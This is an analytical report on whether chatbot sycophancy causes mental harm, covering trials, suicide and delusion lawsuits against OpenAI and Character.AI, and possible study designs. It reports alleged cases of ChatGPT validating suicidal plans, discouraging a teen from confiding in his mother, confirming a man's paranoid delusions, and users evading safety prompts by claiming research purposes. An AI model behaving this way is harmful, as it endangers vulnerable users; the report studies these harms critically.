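Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

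The trial's finding that heavy chatbot users were lonelier is no stronger than a survey finding, even though the trial was randomised. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer because they were lonely. The randomised part of the trial found no effect, and it did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

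Researchers also have to control the amount of use to learn what heavy use does. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and gave 1,506 others from the same pool one conversation. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

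Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions made people sadder to say goodbye, by about six points out of 100, and this gap widened over the month. The warmer versions were also more engaging, but that gap shrank from 11 points to four. The warmth consisted of things like humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, so the result is about attachment to a chatbot, not agreement with the user's beliefs.

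### Trials with distressed people

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people with depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or a high risk of psychosis to either a more validating or a less validating chatbot. Trials of therapy chatbots usually compare the whole product with a waiting list or another treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots for depression and anxiety among 185 adults. One delivered a form of talking therapy and the other was ChatGPT, so they differed in far more than how readily they agreed with users.

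*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that challenged the beliefs of people upset about a breakup. In one structured session, the chatbot brought up a painful belief about the breakup, offered a contradictory interpretation and checked whether the person's feelings had changed. Seven days later, participants were less distressed than people who had only completed assessments, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Distressed people can evidently benefit from a chatbot that questions their beliefs, but the trial did not include a validating chatbot, so it cannot show whether sympathy alone would have worked as well.

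Validation can harm people with OCD in a well-understood way. Many seek reassurance about a fear, feel brief relief and then need reassurance again. The standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, teaches them to face the fear without seeking that relief. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots may undermine this treatment because they offer reassurance at any hour, as often as someone asks.

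*Reassurance Robots* (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, and found people using chatbots compulsively for reassurance, confession and making decisions. The posts can't show whether this made anyone's OCD worse. If it did, even accurate and kindly worded replies could be harmful, because the problem would be that people kept seeking them.

### From these experiments to self-harm

Most people in these experiments were ordinary volunteers. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across personality types and demographic groups, and conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. In the three-week trial, effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties. We can't infer much about mental illness from either finding, since having few friends is very different from having a psychotic episode. The main reasons to expect larger effects in vulnerable people are clinical.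 People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, and case reports describe delusions that grew as a chatbot endorsed them.

In the experiments on quarrels and politics, the chatbots flattered people by agreeing that they had behaved well or held sensible opinions. Agreeing with a depressed person that they are a burden is the opposite of flattery, and a chatbot designed to please might well contradict them. Agreeing with someone who is manic or has a grandiose delusion is much more like flattery, so the experiments support the claim about delusions better than the claim about suicide.

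It is also uncertain whether the effects of one conversation build up over months. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after each session and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly. Three weeks is short compared with some of the reported cases, and the trial limited conversations to 20 turns.

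The evidence over longer periods comes from chat logs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compares two statistical models of the Stanford logs, which came from people who reported psychological harm. In the first model, users' delusional messages affected the chatbot's replies and the replies affected users in turn. This model fitted the logs far better than the second, which left out the chatbot's effect on users.

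Taking the chatbot's earlier replies into account made a user's later messages easier to predict, as one would expect if the chatbot was strengthening the delusions. But people may also return to a subject because their illness is getting worse, and the chatbot's replies might reflect that without causing it. The logs cover the relevant people for long enough, but the replies were not assigned at random, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

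Finally, most of the trials measured opinions, intentions or self-reported everyday actions rather than observed behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann did observe real choices, and the ordinary chatbot had a moderating effect on them. Luettgau and colleagues found that people often say they follow advice on serious problems, which makes it plausible that some would follow bad advice. But someone who takes a suggestion about their career already wanted help with it, whereas most people have strong reasons not to hurt themselves, and far more people think about suicide than attempt it.

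None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. If the 1,364 people in the three-week trial died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, the expected number of deaths during the trial would be:

1,364 × 9 ÷ 100,000 × 3 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.007

Even if sycophancy multiplied the suicide rate by ten, the researchers would almost certainly have seen no deaths. Suicide attempts are more common, but even at 20 times the rate of deaths, the expected total would be 0.14. The lack of reported deaths in such trials is therefore no evidence that validation is safe for suicidal people.

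### Why researchers cannot run the most direct test

The most direct test would randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees with their despair or to one that questions it. No ethics committee should approve that, because the researchers would have good reason to think that replies from the chatbot that agrees might kill participants. Milder studies are also difficult. Luettgau and colleagues write that varying how serious participants' problems were would be "ethically very challenging", and they chose a single short conversation with the general public partly for safety.

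Precautions during a trial also make the chatbot safer than the one people use at home. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check each GPT-4o reply, and replaced any that it flagged as harmful before the participant could read it. They later reviewed the flagged replies and found that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have received at least one piece of potentially harmful advice. Those 22 people got a safer reply, so the trial could not show how they would have acted on the original.

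## Whether a chatbot caused a particular death

Bereaved families and the courts that hear their lawsuits want to know why one particular person died. Even a perfect randomised trial would not show this, because it estimates how many people a chatbot harms or helps.

### Risk in a population and cause in one case

Suppose that sycophantic replies raised the suicide rate among users by 5%. For every 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, there would be 105, and the chatbot would have caused five of them. Someone who blamed the chatbot for a randomly chosen death would be wrong about 95% of the time. If a chatbot multiplies the risk by *r* and never prevents a death, the share of users' deaths that it caused is:

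(*r* − 1) ÷ *r*

In a civil case, the family has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. With statistical evidence alone, they would have to show that it more than doubled the risk.

A chatbot can also cause some deaths while reducing the total number. In the earlier invented example, the warm chatbot that often agrees saved lives overall, but about one in 18 of the people who died would have lived without it.

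Lawyers need evidence about the person who died. The chatbot is more likely to have contributed to the death if a log shows that it talked the person out of phoning a friend, and less likely if the person had barely used it for months.

### The legal tests

Negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

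Under the simplest legal test, but-for cause, a court considers whether the person would have died if the company had not done what it allegedly did wrong. If the alleged wrong is a design that agrees too readily, the court has to imagine the same person talking to a better-designed chatbot. The comparison is usually not with a world without chatbots.

California courts generally ask whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so a long history of depression does not by itself defeat a claim. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the death would have happened without it, so the family still has to address that possibility.

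Foreseeability means that the company could reasonably have expected this kind of harm. OpenAI disputes foreseeability in a Florida case about a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about a user who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was suicidal.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of responsibility to anyone else. But a defendant may be liable if its wrongdoing left the person unable to control the impulse, or if it had a duty to protect the person, as a hospital has towards a patient. Families suing chatbot companies have to show that an exception applies or persuade the court that a foreseeable suicide does not break the chain.

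A family claiming defective design must also show that the design caused the harmful reply. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses certain words over others. The family may therefore struggle to show that a particular design decision produced a particular sentence. Running the same conversation through a differently trained model, as Moore and colleagues did with their chat logs, could help show this, but it could not show how the person would have reacted to the new reply.

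### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT worked as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". Only some of the failures the complaint describes are cases of validation.

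| Alleged failure | Example from the complaint |
|---|---|
| Emotional validation without challenge | Reassured him that many anxious people take comfort in thoughts like his |
| Belief validation | Told him that his view of life as meaningless made sense |
| Action validation | Said part of his plan made "complete sense" and offered to help with a farewell letter |
| Discouraging disclosure | Told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother |
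| Supplying information | Answered questions about suicide methods |
| Failing to escalate | Kept talking after he reported four suicide attempts |

Making ChatGPT less agreeable would not have fixed every problem alleged in the complaint, because a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still answer a dangerous question or fail to alert a parent. In another case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the epilepsy medication that kept their daughter alive. Even if they are right, sycophancy may have had little to do with her death.

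According to the Raine complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about two weeks before he died that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him. If the complaint quotes the exchange accurately and completely, this is perhaps the clearest point in the public record where a different reply might have saved him, because he was describing a way for his family to find out.

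The reply about the sign is also a poor example of sycophancy, because an agreeable chatbot would have told him that leaving it was a good idea. The advice about his mother is closer to validation, since he had just described a difficult conversation with her and may already have been reluctant to say more.

The complaint also quotes better replies. A month before Adam's death, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to", and it often suggested that he reach out for help. The family argues that it then carried on as before.

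### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says he told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

The parents' complaint supports this, since it quotes a message in which Adam says he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That makes it very unlikely that ChatGPT gave him his first suicidal thoughts. But he had lived with such thoughts for about five years, so they don't explain why he died that spring. Other changes in his life might explain the timing. He had lost his place on the basketball team and had moved to online schooling because of a worsening illness. Either change could have deepened his distress and left him more time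 to talk to ChatGPT.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't only encourage him, but weaker evidence that it made no difference, because a reply can recommend a crisis line and also include something harmful.

A third argument is that the user misused the chatbot. OpenAI told the court that, if anything can be called a cause, Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" contributed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (2025). OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and Adam got past some warnings by giving a harmless reason for his questions. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had invited that explanation. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer,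 replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

Breaking the terms of use may affect how much responsibility a court assigns to the company. It has little bearing on whether ChatGPT's replies influenced Adam, since a user who breaks the rules can still be influenced by what he reads.

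In its filing, OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people and that they had ignored him (MLex, 2025). This argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if the signs were obvious to others, they should have been more obvious to a company whose software had, according to the complaint, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Even if other people missed the signs, that would not clear ChatGPT, since several failures can contribute to the same death.

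### What the chat logs can and cannot settle

The public has seen only the passages that each side chose to quote. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, the company added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

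The full transcripts should settle what ChatGPT wrote and when. They would show who first raised each subject, whether ChatGPT's recommendations to seek help came before or after its worst replies, and how often it discouraged Adam from confiding in his family.

Counts from the logs are less informative. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But chatbot replies are long, and some of the mentions may come from the replies OpenAI cites in its defence, which recommended calling a suicide crisis line.

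According to the complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT also rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. The family links this rise to a change in February, when OpenAI stopped listing suicide and self-harm as prohibited content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". If the change made ChatGPT more likely to discuss these subjects, it could have led Adam to use it more. A worsening crisis could also have increased his use without any change to ChatGPT, and one person's logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

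The logs also cannot show what happened away from the screen. In one message, Adam says he tried to let his mother see an injury and she said nothing. The log proves that he wrote this, but not that she saw the injury. OpenAI says he also got information about suicide from a website and another AI service. That matters for the claim that ChatGPT's information caused his death, but much less for the claim that ChatGPT persuaded him to keep quiet.

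The transcripts cannot show what Adam would have done if he had talked to a better chatbot. A jury would have to judge from the available evidence whether he would have told his mother, and whether telling her would have kept him alive.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed this belief over hundreds of hours of conversation and told him he was not crazy.

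The case is mainly about belief validation and depends on two causal links. The link from the delusion to the killing is fairly strong, because a man who did not think his mother was a threat would have had much less reason to attack her. The link from ChatGPT to the delusion is harder to prove. The estate's own complaint describes the delusion as a world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe", which suggests he was already vulnerable. The estate's lawyers may therefore do better to argue that ChatGPT worsened his illness than that ChatGPT started it.

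In the Raine case, these difficulties are roughly reversed. Adam's suicidal thoughts clearly began before he used ChatGPT, and the dispute is about whether its replies helped lead him to act on them or kept other people from stepping in.

Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, and the estate of his mother, Adams, sued separately in a California state court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the two cases overlapped. He refused in April 2026, writing that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive with" whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could decide, for example, that ChatGPT contributed to the killing but that Soelberg took his own life because he had just killed his mother. Seeborg did not rule on either possibility.

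The mother's estate relies on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media. He chose which ones to post, and because he believed that ChatGPT had confirmed his fears, he probably picked the replies that agreed with him.

### The Habib case

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems when he died by suicide, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations over about three months and convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

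OpenAI may find it harder to point to earlier risk factors here than in the Raine case. The lawyers add that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. But this reasoning by elimination works only if investigators can find all the other possible causes. Teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts, so a clean medical record doesn't prove that a boy was well. Adam Raine's parents did not know he was suicidal until after his death.

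The word count is also weak evidence, because philosophers use both words for something good and the count does not show what ChatGPT said about them.

If the chatbot raised these ideas first, "validation" is the wrong word for at least the start of what happened. The allegation would be closer to Pollak's observation that chatbots introduce new ideas, which users then take up. The harm would also be harder to foresee, since a discussion of Greek ethics would not normally trigger a filter for suicidal language. OpenAI could reasonably argue that millions of people discuss the meaning of life without coming to harm. The family can answer that ChatGPT should handle such a conversation differently when the user is known to be 15, or when that is easy to infer.

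### An inquest in England

Coroners have also begun to examine chatbot conversations. In March 2026, an inquest recorded the May 2025 death of Luca Cella Walker, a British teenager, as suicide. His parents had not known that he was struggling. A detective told the inquest that the teenager had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods shortly before he died and had got past its safety prompt by saying the questions were for research, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*.

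The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about why the user was asking, but that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was worried about the effects of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). His remarks were about information and weak safeguards, and do not suggest that ChatGPT agreed with a hopeless belief. An English inquest establishes who died and when, where and how, but cannot decide whether a company is legally liable.

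### The Character.AI cases and what rulings establish

The first major American case concerned Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of the characters and died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in 2025 the court let most of it proceed.

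At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, accurately describes some of her claims against Google, another defendant, as "sufficiently alleged". The judge let her try to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death, but did not find that it had.

She never had to prove at trial that the chatbot caused the death, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones, to avoid legal costs, publicity or the release of internal documents. Families may settle because they can't face a trial. The settlements therefore don't indicate whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

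A victory for the company might not have shown whether its chatbot caused the death either, because a court that accepted one of its defences could dismiss the case without considering causation. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that the American constitution protects what its chatbots say. It also argued that product liability law did not apply because it provided a service, and that it had no relevant legal duty. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed the product claims because they focused on design features.

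Companies may also invoke Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not protect OpenAI, because OpenAI itself publishes what ChatGPT writes.

### Where the cases stood in late 2026

In February 2026, a California judge brought 12 lawsuits against OpenAI together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, known as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. In August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge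 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

By 1 December, the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the shared legal questions and company documents, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

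State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite encouragement of suicide and delusions as examples of harm, and sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. California's attorney general sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

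These suits rest largely on consumer protection law, which concerns what a company told the public. A state can generally show that a safety claim was misleading without proving that the product killed a particular person, so some states could win while the cause of Adam Raine's death, or any other, remained in dispute. The states' lawyers may still obtain internal records of what OpenAI knew about sycophancy and when. Those records could help families argue that the harm was foreseeable, but they would be little help in showing what any one user would otherwise have done.

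## Studies that could tell cause from coincidence

Lawsuits can at best explain individual deaths, and existing trials have been far too small to detect an effect on suicide. Better studies are possible, but most would have to measure an outcome less severe than death or use data that only chatbot companies hold.

### Why a trial can't use suicide as its outcome

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose a more validating chatbot raised this rate by a fifth, to 16.8. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. To meet both standards in a one-year trial, they would need *n* people in each group:

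*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates, 0.00014 and 0.000168. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard.

*n* = 7.84 × 0.000308 ÷ 0.000028² ≈ 3.1 million

The trial would have 6.2 million participants and would compare about 430 deaths in the group given the less validating chatbot with about 520 in the other group. In practice it would have to be larger, because participants can use other chatbots. If a quarter of the people given the less validating chatbot switched to a validating one and faced the higher risk, the trial would need 11.2 million participants.

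The table shows how the number changes with the outcome. The second row assumes that suicide attempts are 20 times as common as deaths.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 14 vs 16.8 per 100,000 | 3.1 million |
| Suicide attempts, general population | 280 vs 336 per 100,000 | 154,000 |
| Suicide, among people at extreme risk | 1% vs 1.2% | 43,000 |
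| Hopelessness score | 0.2 standard deviations | 400 |

### Trials with safer outcomes

A trial measuring hopelessness is feasible, even if a third of the participants drop out. Researchers could give everyone a warm chatbot and instruct half the chatbots to question hopeless beliefs as well. No participant would get a more validating chatbot than they could already use at home, and clinicians could step in if someone got worse. Random assignment would balance illness, loneliness and loss of sleep between the two groups on average, as in the completed sycophancy trials.

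Such a trial could also record whether participants contacted a friend, a counsellor or a doctor. It should measure what they did as well as what they intended, since people often don't act on their intentions.

The weakness of this design is that it measures hopelessness as a substitute for suicide, and a treatment can improve a substitute measure while making the real outcome worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death, until a large trial found that some of these drugs made patients more likely to die. A chatbot that reduced hopelessness scores might still respond badly when someone was close to attempting suicide.

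Trials of therapy chatbots could also help if researchers reported how much the chatbots agreed with people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adding sycophancy and psychological safety to CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting medical trials that involve AI.

### Following people from before they become ill

A prospective cohort study follows people over time without assigning them to use or avoid a chatbot. Researchers measure everyone's health at the start, record their chatbot use and see who later becomes ill. They can remove much of the confounding and reverse causation by comparing people who were equally well at the start.

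Research on depression shows how much study design can matter. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a one-off survey, found that daily AI users scored 1.08 points higher for depression than people who didn't use AI. Several of the same researchers then used repeated surveys to imitate a randomised trial in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), treating people who used AI at least several times a week as the treatment group. At follow-up, frequent users were 0.18 points better off than the others on a scale from 0 to 27. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse, so the study found no clear effect in either direction.

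The obvious explanation is that depressed people use AI more, not that AI makes people depressed. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for follow-up, and those who had become very ill may have been the least likely to return. The frequent users had also started using AI before the study began, so their starting scores would already have reflected any harm from their first few weeks of use. The surveys ended in January 2025 and covered AI use for any purpose, including work. Perlis and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

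Measuring illness too late can also hide harm. In their survey, Varadarajan and colleagues asked about AI use over the past year but adjusted for participants' distress over the past 30 days. If bad replies had made some participants more distressed, the adjustment would have removed part of that effect.

A cohort study of psychosis would also need to recruit people at high risk. At the usual rate, a study of 100,000 ordinary adults would find only about 27 new cases a year, and few of those people would be heavy chatbot users.

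Even a good cohort study can miss changes between questionnaires. Someone who is well in January, starts to become manic in March and talks to a chatbot all night in April would look like a healthy person whom the chatbot had made ill. Frequent questionnaires and sleep trackers would help show whether the mania or the heavy chatbot use came first. Researchers would also need participants' chat logs, because hours of use don't measure how often a chatbot agreed with someone.

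### Comparing people with themselves

In a case-crossover study, researchers find people who have had a crisis and compare each person's chats just before it with that person's earlier chats. A person's genes, childhood and long-standing diagnoses are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference between the chats. Epidemiologists developed this method to study sudden triggers, such as heavy exertion before a heart attack.

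Suppose 200 people who survived a suicide attempt share their chat logs. For each person, researchers check whether the chatbot agreed with a hopeless belief during the two days before the attempt, and during two days a month earlier. Only people whose answers differ between the two periods affect the result. If 40 people received such agreement only before the attempt and 16 received it only in the earlier period, the odds ratio is:

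40 ÷ 16 = 2.5

More frequent agreement in the days before an attempt than in an earlier period would suggest that agreement raises the risk, but people's moods also differ between the two periods. Suppose the chatbot agrees with one in five hopeless messages in both periods, and that this does no harm. Someone who sends two such messages in the earlier period has a 36% chance of receiving agreement at least once. If they send ten in the days before the attempt, the chance is 89%. The odds ratio would be about 15, only because the person sent more hopeless messages as they got worse.

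Researchers could avoid this error by comparing the share of hopeless messages the chatbot agreed with, which in this example is 20% in both periods. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people may phrase their despair differently as a crisis approaches and so get different replies.

The method is also much better at detecting sudden triggers than slow effects. If months of agreement had gradually deepened someone's despair, the chatbot would have been agreeing with them in both periods, and the study could miss the harm. The study would also cover only survivors unless families shared the logs of people who had died.

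### Releasing a less agreeable model in stages

A company could give a less sycophantic model to a randomly chosen half of its users, and to the other half a few weeks later. This randomised trial would be easier to justify than most because everyone would eventually get the safer model. OpenAI already tested its April 2025 update on a small group of users before the full release, but mainly learned whether they liked it.

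An experiment would need only a small fraction of OpenAI's users. If the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning fell from the company's estimate of 0.15% to 0.12%, it would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the drop in a single week. Each group would be less than 0.03% of OpenAI's weekly users.

However, users' messages are an imperfect measure of how they feel. Users might confide less in a chatbot that challenged them, so the number of worrying messages could fall without anyone feeling better. OpenAI also can't tell whether a user who stops logging in has died, switched to Gemini or lost interest. A good study would need questionnaires or, with users' consent, links to their health records.

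The researchers would also have to test the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Some ran through the ordinary chat interface and others through the developer connection that most automated tests use, and the results differed greatly between the two. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. If OpenAI had moved a random group of users to GPT-5 before the rest, it could have learned a great deal about the effects of validation, though GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

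If a company releases a model in one country before another, researchers can estimate its effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose crisis messages fall from 150 to 120 per 100,000 users in the country with the new model, and from 150 to 140 in the other country. The estimated effect is a fall of 20 per 100,000, because the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. The method controls for stable differences between the countries and for trends they share, but not for an event that affects only one of them.

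*Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) used this method to study a Chinese counselling forum that introduced a chatbot. It compared the activity of the forum's counsellors with that of counsellors on a platform without a chatbot, and with their own activity in the same months of the previous year. Two comparisons with different weaknesses are more convincing than one if they agree. However, the study did not measure whether users came to harm.

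*Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers* (Cuddy, Currie and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to self-harm, using linked government records in South Carolina. It found that a student's death by self-harm made a self-harm diagnosis nearly 50% more likely among the student's peers. Deaths from assaults and transport accidents had no comparable effect, so grief alone is an unlikely explanation. A chatbot study could make the same kind of check by comparing an update that made the chatbot agree less with an equally large update that didn't.

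As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used such a method to estimate the effect of chatbot validation on suicide or psychosis.

### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes some people's exposure, much as a trial would. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks like a good candidate because it arrived suddenly and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

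Østergaard regards the update as a turning point. According to The Decoder, he describes a dramatic rise in reports of chatbot-related delusions since the month of the update. Monthly views of his original article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300. But page views, like the emails he receives, also rise when the press covers a subject. Press coverage also prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update, which responded to a New York Times article about users whose chatbots had "sent them spiraling".

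In the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, harm most often began in the second and third quarters of 2025. This timing seems to offer better evidence, but there are other possible explanations for it. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced memory across chats in the same month as the update. ChatGPT could then bring up a user's delusion in a new conversation, which might reinforce it even if the model was no more agreeable. ChatGPT was also growing fast, from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to 850 million that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues.

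The timing of the reports could also have produced the cluster by itself. The Human Line Project's data begin on 7 August 2025, and symptoms typically lasted four months. Someone who reported a typical episode as it ended that August would have become ill in April, whatever OpenAI had done. People who became ill in early 2024 were less likely to be looking for somewhere to report it, and those who became ill in early 2026 had little time to report it before the data ended on 2 February. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a usable date.

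A fair comparison also needs a stable period before the update, but Reddit posts about emotional use of ChatGPT had been increasing since May 2024. The monitoring method that Dai and colleagues developed could have detected this trend by October 2024, six months before the update. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute some of this growth to the update. GPT-4o was also sycophantic before and after those few days, so the update only increased users' existing exposure to sycophancy.

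National death statistics would not help either. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 490 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would have died by suicide in any four days. If the update had reached all of them and raised that rate by a fifth, it would have caused about 100 extra deaths, among roughly 8,000 suicides worldwide in those four days. Chance alone can easily move that total by 90 in either direction.

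OpenAI may have the data for a better study. It began releasing the update on 24 April, and if some users got it a day or two before others, researchers could compare the two groups' conversations on the same dates. That would show whether the update changed what people wrote, though not how many came to harm.

### When a chatbot that people value disappears

Making a chatbot less agreeable can also upset people who are attached to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions when a company changed, restricted or shut down a chatbot that people used for companionship. They include the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the model's removal in August 2025, which some users experienced as a personal loss.

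For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 44 forums for users of the affected chatbots. Software checked each one for signs of anxiety, suicidal thoughts and other distress. The researchers estimated the trend over the 90 days before each event and looked for a sudden change in the 14 days from its start. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in what people were posting.

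| Sign of distress | Average change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, so the evidence for an average increase is suggestive. The evidence is stronger for changes that removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. The odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more after these changes than after others (interval 10% to 91%). Loneliness rose more when companies gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

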